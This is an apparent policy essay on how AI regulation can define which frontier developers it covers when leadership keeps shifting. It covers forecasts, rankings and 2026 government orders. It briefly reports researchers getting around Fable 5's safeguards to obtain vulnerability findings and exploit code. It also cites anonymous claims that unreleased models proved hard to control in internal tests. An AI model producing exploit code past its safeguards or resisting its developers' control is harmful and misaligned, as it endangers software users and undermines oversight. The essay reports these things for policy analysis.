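# Designing AI regulation that works regardless of which developer ends up leading

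## What a rule attaches to, and how the lead in AI can change

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules on how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Some of it concerns frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Governments have asked these companies, or proposed to require them, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report accidents and guard against theft. Some proposals would also require them to get permission before releasing a model. Each of these requirements needs a definition of who must comply.

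The definition is difficult to write because it has to last. A legislator who drafts one in December 2026 is in effect choosing which companies will have duties in 2029, when the strongest models may come from a company that nobody in the legislature had in mind. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on very large models, shows how quickly a definition can become outdated. It covered models whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeded 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini. These models got better answers by working on a question for longer, whereas earlier progress had come mostly from bigger training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that o1-mini would almost certainly have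 fallen below California's threshold, although it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

### Five kinds of trigger

A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a developer, model or activity under it. The simplest trigger is a company's name. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. A commitment, order or designation that covers specific companies by name is a named-firm rule. Nobody has to measure anything to apply it, but a company not on the list has no duties under it.

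An entity threshold depends on a fact about the company, such as its revenue or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on computing.

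A model threshold is based on a property of the model, usually the compute used to train it. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets its default threshold for models that pose "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 1047. A threshold could also be based on other properties, such as the model's score on a test of whether it can find software vulnerabilities.

A particular use of AI can also trigger a rule. Until March 2025, Texas legislators considered HB 1709, a bill that would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect a consumer's access to things like banking, insurance or a job. It would have applied regardless of who built the underlying model or how large it was.

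Finally, ecosystem-level rules attach to something that many developers or users share, such as chips, cloud services or incident reporting. Toner and Fist, summarising an early series of expert workshops on frontier regulation, suggest that companies that rent out computing power could be required to check the identity of customers who want very large amounts of it and ask how they intend to use it. Regulators could apply such a rule without predicting which customer will turn out to matter.

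These categories are not entirely distinct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, groups thresholds by whether they concern the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself or its impact. It puts training compute under cost. That seems accurate, since compute measures what went into a model and gives only a rough idea of what the model can do. But statutes apply compute thresholds to each model separately, so "model threshold" is still the more useful name.

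Toner and Fist draw another distinction that applies to all five kinds. "Frontier AI" may mean the best current models, a group that changes as the field advances, or every model above a fixed level of risk. A fixed threshold covers more models each year, including many that are far behind the best. A moving definition keeps covering the leading models, but it stops covering last year's, even though they have not become any safer.

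### The trigger and the duty

A law can set a threshold for models or for companies, and either kind of threshold can bring duties about models or about companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a statute that would apply to any developer with at least one model above 10^26 FLOP and would regulate the whole company, such as how it guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for saboteurs among its staff. A law could also pick out companies by their spending and require each one to publish an up-to-date account of how every model it offers the public should behave.

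A rule can fail in its trigger or in the duty it imposes. Suppose a spending threshold correctly identifies the leading developer, but the only duty is to publish test results when a model goes on sale. If the developer keeps its best model for its own use, the public still learns nothing about that model.

The heavier the duty, the more accurate its trigger needs to be. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of duties from disclosure to something like the supervision of nuclear power plants, with a licence for each site and continuous inspection. Wrongly requiring thirty companies to file a short annual form would be a nuisance, but wrongly placing resident inspectors in them would be a scandal. A legislator who expected that scandal might sensibly set the threshold much higher and accept that it will miss some dangerous developers.

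A rule is under-inclusive when it misses parties that pose the risk, and over-inclusive when it covers parties that do not. The Texas bill is over-inclusive. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer who advertises a job on social media relies on an algorithm to choose who sees the ad, and so might have had to write an impact assessment for posting it.

A single threshold can miss developers it should cover and cover ones it shouldn't. Bommasani and colleagues warn against triggers based on ordinary measures of company size, such as the number of employees. DeepSeek was a small company when its models became influential, and even OpenAI and Anthropic looked modest by headcount. A headcount rule could therefore miss the developers that matter while covering a huge established firm in another industry that is only trying AI out. Compute thresholds can develop both problems too, but more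 slowly. More ordinary models cross a fixed line as computing gets cheaper, while some very capable models stay below it as developers learn to get more from each operation. SB 1047's drafters anticipated the first of these changes and added a second condition, that the training compute cost at least $100 million, but this didn't help cover capable models below the compute line.

### What it means to lead

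All this would matter less if everyone agreed on who the leading developers were. In December 2026 the answer depends on what one counts.

Anthropic and OpenAI are tied on capability, but Anthropic is ahead on revenue. Their best public models both score about 174 on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh puts Anthropic's run rate (recent sales extrapolated to a full year) at $81 billion, while OpenAI's is heading for about $70 billion.

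OpenAI leads by a wide margin in users. 林 (2026) reports in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* that, according to the traffic analysts Similarweb, ChatGPT received 55.7% of October's visits to generative AI websites, Google's Gemini 24.2% and Anthropic's Claude 11.5%. These figures leave out mobile apps, including much of Gemini's use on Android phones, so a regulator who counted app use too would find a smaller gap.

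AI companies rank differently again when measured by downloads of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that make them work) anyone can download and run. *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026) reports that on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, Alibaba's Qwen family had about 2.05 billion downloads in 2026 by mid-August, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Developers who pay for models by the request also lean towards Chinese ones, at least in some places. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) notes that the six most popular models in the summer of 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, all came from Chinese organisations, with Anthropic seventh.

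A legislator therefore has to decide which kind of lead a rule applies to. Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing a threshold that fits the rule's purpose. A rule meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability would use test results, and a rule meant to limit the harm when a widely used system breaks would use the number of users. The advice is sound but hard to follow for open-weight models, whose developers often do not know who is running them or for what. Capability is the best threshold for the gravest risks, but it is also the one regulators and companies agree least about how to measure. Draft laws still use revenue and compute largely because they can be counted.

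### Five ways the lead can change

The lead has moved before and will presumably move again. There are five leadership changes that a rule might have to cope with.

1. Known firms swap places. Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026).
2. A richly funded newcomer leads. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023, and by March 2025 its Grok-3 was already among the frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues listed; a similar company could go one step further and take first place.
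3. A cheap newcomer leads. Someone finds a training method that needs a hundredth of the usual computation, and a company with forty employees and almost no revenue releases the best model in the world.
4. A foreign or open-weight developer leads. Alibaba posts a model that is better than any American one, and by the evening copies of it are running on thousands of computers whose owners have no contract with Alibaba.
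5. The leader keeps its best model internal. OpenAI has an unreleased model that does better than its strongest public one, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the company's own measure of how well a model predicts text, as Parekh describes.

Several of these changes can happen at once. DeepSeek rose as a small, foreign company with open-weight models, and a rule that could handle any one of those traits might still fail when all three occur together.

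Changes in the lead are most informative when one rule design keeps working and another fails. If Anthropic and OpenAI trade places, any rule that covers both still works, even one that just lists companies by name. With a newcomer that spends little, the choice of rule matters more. A threshold of $1 billion in spending would leave it out, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might too, while one based on test results could still cover it. For models used only internally, it matters whether duties begin during training or at release, whatever the trigger.

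When the lead changes, the first question is whether the rule covers the new leader, in practice as well as on paper. An unexpected leader is a company the regulator was not watching, so a rule that relies on companies to report themselves is weakest in that case. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide whether they were in scope, and very few acknowledged any duty under it. One advantage of training compute, they argue, is that an outsider, such as the data centre operator, may be able to check it.

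It also matters how soon coverage begins. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Test results come only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release, which is too late for any duty about how to train the model safely. Entity thresholds based on last year's accounts also lag. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and reportedly $65 billion by the end of July 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*), so a regulator using the 2025 accounts that summer would have seen a company about a seventh of the size. The delay would have been harmless in Anthropic's case, because $9 billion is already above any threshold a legislature is likely to set. But for a newcomer that reached the front within a year of starting, the duties could take effect only after it had built a dangerous model. The words "or plans to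 spend" in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would remove some of this delay if the company is candid about its plans.

A legislature could guarantee that it never misses a new leader by covering everyone who trains a model of any kind, including universities and hospitals, but this would burden harmless developers needlessly. It would also strain the regulator, because few governments employ many people who can understand a frontier developer's safety documents. If those people had to review harmless companies' paperwork, they would have less time for the company that has just taken the lead.

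## The record of predicting who would lead

A legislature that knew which companies would be leading in three years could avoid much of this trouble. It could name those companies, or set a threshold just below them, and leave everyone else alone. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many well-placed people have predicted who would lead, and enough time has passed to check their predictions.

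### Early forecasts

Google was the first company people wrote off. The day after ChatGPT's release, Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, tweeted that Google "may be only a year or two away from total disruption". In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer wrote, "we aren't positioned to win this arms race and neither is OpenAI". The engineer expected open-source developers to beat both. As late as November 2024, the technology critic Ed Zitron cited Google as an example of a company that no longer knew how to grow.

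Google did not decline. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, compares Zitron's talk with the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet, whose revenue rose from $307 billion in 2023 to $403 billion in 2025 and grew another 23% year on year in the first half of 2026. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of any model on Epoch AI's benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leaked memo was also wrong about who would win, since open-weight models have stayed behind. However, Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average.

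Other forecasters expected that no one would catch the early leaders. In June 2023 an investor in Delhi asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether a small team with $10 million could build something comparable to OpenAI's models. Altman answered that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", then added that it was the investor's job to try anyway. Anthropic had told investors, in a pitch that TechCrunch reported in April 2023, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

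Anthropic's forecast cannot be judged yet, because the "subsequent cycles" it refers to have barely started. No developer had visibly pulled ahead by November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on public models. Altman's answer became outdated sooner, as DeepSeek showed nineteen months later.

Some companies that looked like leaders dropped out. Inflection, a start-up co-founded by Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and joined the White House commitments the next month. In November 2023 it called its new model "the second most capable LLM in the world today". Four months later Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and Inflection gave up trying to build leading models. Character.AI, which made chatbot companions, also dropped out, but more slowly. Investors valued it at $1 billion in March 2023. Google hired its founders back in August 2024 and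 paid for a licence to its technology, and in October 2026 what remained of the company announced its bankruptcy.

Both cases pose a problem for rules that apply to a company. Inflection still existed after March 2024, so a duty imposed on it would still have applied, but the people who knew how to build its models were working at Microsoft.

These stories are weaker evidence than they seem, because people repeat forecasts that went badly wrong and forget dull ones that came true, such as "Google will still be near the front in 2026". The whole record of who was in front is a better test.

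### The DeepSeek surprise

Forecasters failed to anticipate DeepSeek. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, put the American lead over China in AI at two or three years. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by the people behind a hedge fund, released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind as OpenAI's o1. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of R1's base model cost under $6 million, which made investors fear that strong models would need fewer chips than they had assumed.

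The index shows that the alarm was partly justified. In scores that Epoch AI published at the end of 2025, R1 has 139 points and o1, which was a month old when R1 came out, has 142. Every other company's best model at the time scored 134 or below, so R1 moved DeepSeek from outside the top five to second place in the world. But DeepSeek never took first place, and Anthropic passed it within five weeks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was between fifth and seventh, depending on the version of the index.

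DeepSeek had hidden very little of its progress. It had published a strong general model in May 2024 and previewed R1 that November. Someone whose job was to watch Chinese developers could have anticipated R1, and some people did. But a regulator with a fixed list of American companies would have had no reason to watch DeepSeek.

Schmidt's estimate was too long even without R1. Epoch AI calculates that between 2023 and the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every model that took first place in those years was American, so a foreign leader is still hypothetical on this measure, but it is normal for a foreign developer to be a few months behind.

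### How often first place changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after GPT-4, up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

GPT-4's long lead helps to explain the forecasts of 2023. By that autumn, OpenAI had been ahead for months with no apparent challenger, and it was reasonable to suppose that AI would continue to have one clear leader. Several of the first rules on advanced AI date from the same period.

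The seven-week figure is for models, but the laws in question mostly bind companies. According to the end-of-2025 scores, a new model took first place twelve times between GPT-4's release and the end of 2025. In five of those cases, OpenAI replaced its own model. The other seven were changes of company, and they all happened between February 2024 and November 2025, about one every three months.

Over that whole period of 1,023 days, OpenAI was in first place for 822 days, Google for 161 and Anthropic for 40. Someone who predicted in March 2023 that OpenAI would stay in first place would have been right 80% of the time. This is a better record than the usual talk of constant upheaval suggests, and it counts against the view that nobody can predict the leader at all. But a rule that bound only OpenAI would have missed the leading developer on the other 201 days, and nobody could have known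 in advance which days those would be.

All these numbers depend on small differences in score. Epoch AI counts a new leader whenever the top score is beaten, however narrowly, and it notes that some leads ended on differences within the margin of error. It also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. Google led in the summer of 2024 according to the scores published at the end of 2025, but Anthropic led according to those published in June 2026.

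Anthropic's return to the top is another example. At the end of 2025 it was third, behind Google and OpenAI, and few people would have picked it to lead within six months. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a technology news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. It was Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two years earlier. But the table Epoch AI published with its study of leads still puts OpenAI ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. Either way, the two companies were practically level, and Google, first at the end of 2025 by the scores of the time, was six points back.

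The June scores are not strictly comparable with those behind the two companies' tie in November, because Epoch AI changed its statistical method on 4 November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). If a law imposed duties on "the top-ranked developer", a change in a research group's statistical model could shift those duties to a different company, just as changes in AI could.

### The companies behind the leader

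Most proposals target a group of developers rather than the leader alone, and the group may be much easier to predict. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for basing rules on the company partly for this reason. They count only five to ten American firms that make frontier systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce.

As a small test of this, the table uses the index to rank developers by their best available model at three year-ends and in June 2026. The first three rows use scores Epoch AI published at the end of 2025, and the last row uses scores from June 2026.

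| Date | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mistral | 01.AI | Stability AI |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | xAI |
| End of 2025 | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Alibaba |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Alibaba |

Turnover here means the share of places that go to companies that did not hold one of them on the previous date. The holder of first place changed in two of the three intervals, so turnover is 67%. In the top three, the only change was Google replacing Mistral, so turnover is 1 out of 9 places, or 11%. In the top five, three companies were new at the end of 2024, one at the end of 2025 and one in June 2026, so turnover is 5 out of 15 places, or 33%.

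The group looks about twice as stable as first place, and the top three look very stable. But the first row is weak evidence, because Epoch has little data on early models. Stability AI, a British start-up, is on the list because of a version of one of Meta's models, which scored 116.59. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 116.65. Google is missing only because Epoch dates that model to February 2024, although Google launched it in December 2023. Counting it in 2023 would lower the top-five turnover to 27%.

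The third row is also less reliable than it looks. In the June 2026 version of the index, OpenAI was first at the end of 2025 and DeepSeek, not Alibaba, was fifth. That puts OpenAI first on all four dates, so turnover in first place falls to zero, while turnover in the top five rises to 40%. Annual snapshots are a poor way to measure first place because the leader changed several times between them. In both versions, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have filled the top three places on every date since the end of 2024, in varying order.

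The lower places are less settled. A regulator who listed the top five companies at the end of 2023 and never revised the list would have covered two of the top five in June 2026. A list from the end of 2024 would have covered three, and one from the end of 2025 would have covered four. An unrevised list would therefore have lost roughly one company a year.

A longer list would have done better. Google, Microsoft and Meta were familiar names in 2023, and anyone asked for ten American companies likely to matter would have included all three. Only xAI, founded that year, would have been hard to foresee, though its launch was well publicized. On this evidence, Ball and Ramakrishnan's count is about right, and an informed legislator could have named most of the American front runners years in advance. Such a list would have missed the Chinese developers. Alibaba was in the top five in June 2026,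 and Z.ai was half a point behind it.

People in Washington already talk as if the group of leading developers were settled. In July 2026, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* described the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the three men "racing hardest to build superhuman AI". All three had called for outside testing of frontier models. The article also reported that some critics fear rules written around these companies would entrench them, because they already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require. If that happened, the group would be stable partly because of the rules. The record of low turnover comes from years with few binding rules, so it is not evidence for or against this effect.

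### What forecasters got right

People have been better at predicting how good the best AI would be than who would build it. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, respondents expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their only large error was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

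Todd (2026), a writer on AI, is harsher in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months and found most too slow. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, did worst along with the general public. Experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The actual score passed 32% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The two reviews' findings are closer than they appear, since the survey that did well looked only one year ahead and most of the forecasts Todd scored looked further ahead.

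The revenue forecasts matter more for regulation, because several proposals use revenue or spending as a trigger. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's account they had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that many readers found wildly aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would be making $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was then making about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high.

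*AI 2027* called its leading company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. The scenario could be roughly right about the pace of AI, and too low on revenue, without predicting which company would lead. Regulation can avoid that prediction too. A rule that names the wrong company misses the leader entirely, while a rule with a size threshold only requires its drafters to guess how large a leading developer will be. A guess that is too low, as most have been, still covers the leader, though it also burdens smaller companies that cross the threshold as the industry grows.

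Prediction markets are of limited help. On Polymarket, people bet on which company will have the best model at the end of a given month, and a leaderboard based on users' votes between anonymous answers settles the bets. OpenAI began 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, as the clear favourite for that month, but within hours of the launch presentation its odds had collapsed and Google was the favourite. On the Epoch index, though, GPT-5 took first place the same day and kept it for 61 days. The traders may have been right about the leaderboard, but it measures a different kind of lead from the index. The bets also run only for weeks or months, so even a perfect record would be little help to a legislator trying to predict who will lead in 2029.

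### Two cases that the market overtook

Competition law offers a longer record of what happens when a government brings a case against one company and the industry changes before the case ends. Two large American cases ended in the trial courts within three months of each other in 2025.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020. It argued that the company had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. It wanted the court to break the company up. The argument depended on the FTC's definition of the market, which counted Snapchat as a competitor but not TikTok.

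Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's monopoly case on 18 November 2025. He noted that the court's early opinions in the case had not mentioned TikTok, which by the time of the trial was "Meta's fiercest rival". Americans now spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends. Mostly they watched short videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok. Boasberg wrote that it might once have made sense to treat social networking and social media as separate markets, but "that wall has since broken down". The FTC had to show that Meta was breaking the law now or was about to, so proof of a monopoly in 2014 or 2020 wasn't enough.

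This may mean that the market had solved the problem before the court ruled, or it may mean that a company with good lawyers can defend itself for five years, until a case that was sound at the start no longer is. The judge did not have to choose, since the only question was whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling. Regulators face the same practical difficulty on either reading, because the FTC had to define the market at the start and was then stuck with that definition.

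The Google search case went differently. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, largely by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. By the time he ruled on a remedy, on 2 September 2025, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine. Mehta wrote that the "emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case."

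The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but Mehta refused to order the sale. His ruling did forbid exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and Gemini chatbot app, and it required Google to share some search data with competitors. Mehta said the task required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was "not exactly a judge's forte".

Google's share of search had hardly changed in those five years, as Mehta pointed out, so the company the government had named was still the right one when the remedy came. This supports naming firms where dominance lasts. But the order also has a new part, meant to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to AI chatbots, where ChatGPT still gets far more web visits than Gemini. The order therefore bars the runner-up in that market from exclusive deals that the leader is free to sign.

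Both cases took about five years. If first place in AI kept passing between companies as often as it has on the index since early 2024, it would change about twenty times in five years. A safety regulator could move faster than an antitrust court because it would not have to prove a monopoly, but even a one-year proceeding against the leading developer would often end with a different company in the lead.

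### Models that no public ranking includes

Every figure on turnover so far comes from models that companies have released or let outsiders test, and these increasingly exclude the developers' best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the companies had struggled to make the models safe enough to release, and that researchers had found them difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

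These sources are anonymous, and many are worried employees who may want outsiders to share their alarm. Firmer evidence that such models exist came in August 2026, when Anthropic described one, called Model 2, in a risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Mills's sources described a larger gap in November, but both accounts could be true, since theirs came later and may concern newer models.

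A public ranking can be wrong about who leads because it leaves out unreleased models. In early April 2026 OpenAI led the index with GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158, and Anthropic's best public model scored just under 156. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that on 7 April Anthropic said it was withholding a stronger model, Mythos Preview, because of the damage hackers could do with it. Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, which scored 161. If Mythos Preview was close to that good, Anthropic was probably ahead of everything OpenAI was selling in early April. It is still unclear which company was leading, because OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies.

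Developers can also withhold some of a model's abilities when they release it. OpenAI said in September that it would offer its Astra model widely but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A benchmark run on the public version of such a model may understate the abilities the company has developed.

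Internal models may also make the past record a poor guide to who will lead. In its 2023 pitch, Anthropic assumed that a lead would at some point start to reinforce itself, because the best models would help build the next ones. The people who spoke to Mills listed AI research among the areas where the unreleased models had improved fastest. If one company's models speed up its research enough, first place, which changed companies seven times in less than two years, could stop changing hands. Public scores show little sign of this, since Anthropic and OpenAI are level, but a runaway lead would begin inside a company and appear in public scores only later.

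Some people at both companies want to go further and reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. If the companies did so anyway, rankings of released models would omit the most capable ones, and a regulator could identify the leading developer only by requiring companies to disclose what they had built.

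## Commitments and orders addressed to named companies

In July 2023, the US government obtained voluntary promises from named AI developers. In June 2026, it again addressed developers by name, in an order that took one of the two strongest public models offline for 18 days.

### The lists of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), lists their main promises. They would do more security testing, treat model weights (the trained parameters) as core intellectual property, develop watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each system could do and what it was unsuitable for. Promises about particular models covered only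 those more powerful overall than any model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The commitments were unenforceable, and they combined a list of named companies with a capability threshold that had no agreed measure.

Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. xAI and DeepSeek never joined, but both were very new at the time of the White House event in July 2023. xAI had announced itself nine days earlier, and DeepSeek started that month.

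The original seven signatories included four of the top five developers on Epoch AI's June 2026 index, all but Alibaba. The list did better than the index's own top five from the end of 2023, which included only two of the June 2026 leaders, probably because the White House invited large, rich companies as well as those that already had strong models. The clearest example of a signatory that did not remain a leading developer was Inflection, which gave up building leading models eight months after signing.

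The second list came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Britain and South Korea obtained promises from 16 companies. These promises went further than the earlier ones: according to the UK government, the companies agreed that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. xAI signed this time, as did Mistral of France and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025, including Nvidia and the Chinese start-up MiniMax.

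The Seoul list included Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company now called Z.ai that was just outside the top five in June 2026, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek. DeepSeek had still signed neither set of commitments in January 2025, when R1 made it the second-best developer in the world. A voluntary list can include foreign companies, which most national laws don't, but only if those companies agree to sign.

Choosing which companies to name was easier than getting them to keep their commitments. At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the promised access.

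### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

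The letter gave no details of the danger, as Anthropic complained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards prompted the letter. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. These included its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

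There may have been a good reason for the rule not to cover rivals. Behind its safeguards, Fable had the full hacking ability of Mythos, which Anthropic described as greater than any other model's. An official could reasonably have worried that people who had found a small gap in the safeguards would soon find a large one. In that case, it would not matter that weaker models could find the same few bugs. Without the government's reasons, nobody outside can tell whether this was the worry.

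The legal basis was new. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company in confidence that a particular export needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Commerce cited. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the second covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. It also applied the second power, which is tied to particular countries, to foreigners from every country.

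Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* judged the support for the order novel and uncertain. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had evaluated every model against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The following month, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

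Commerce lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, by Fortune's (2026) count. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, a week after one of Anthropic's customers sued. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. According to Spencer Fane, Commerce set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

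### The request to OpenAI

On the day some users regained access to Mythos, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the release, according to Quartz (2026). About 20 partners were to get access, and Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI described the limit as voluntary, and officials did not need a legal basis to request it. But the government had just taken a competitor's best product off the market with 90 minutes' notice, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

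In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default and said it expected a general release within weeks. By November it had publicly released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Although the two companies' models raised the same kind of concern, Anthropic received a legal order after release, while OpenAI received a request before release. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview, on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing only about a third as much text. There may have been good reasons for the different treatment, since OpenAI had shown officials its model in advance and nobody had reported a way around its safeguards. However, Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable before launch, so early cooperation cannot fully explain the difference.

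### A threshold that only some companies can learn

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that was supposed to make such dealings with companies more systematic. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help them choose those partners.

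On paper, this part of the order sets a threshold for models and names no company. It covers any developer whose model is good enough at hacking, however new the company is. The order also rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence. Commerce did not technically break that rule in June, because it relied on export law instead, though the distinction probably made little difference to Anthropic.

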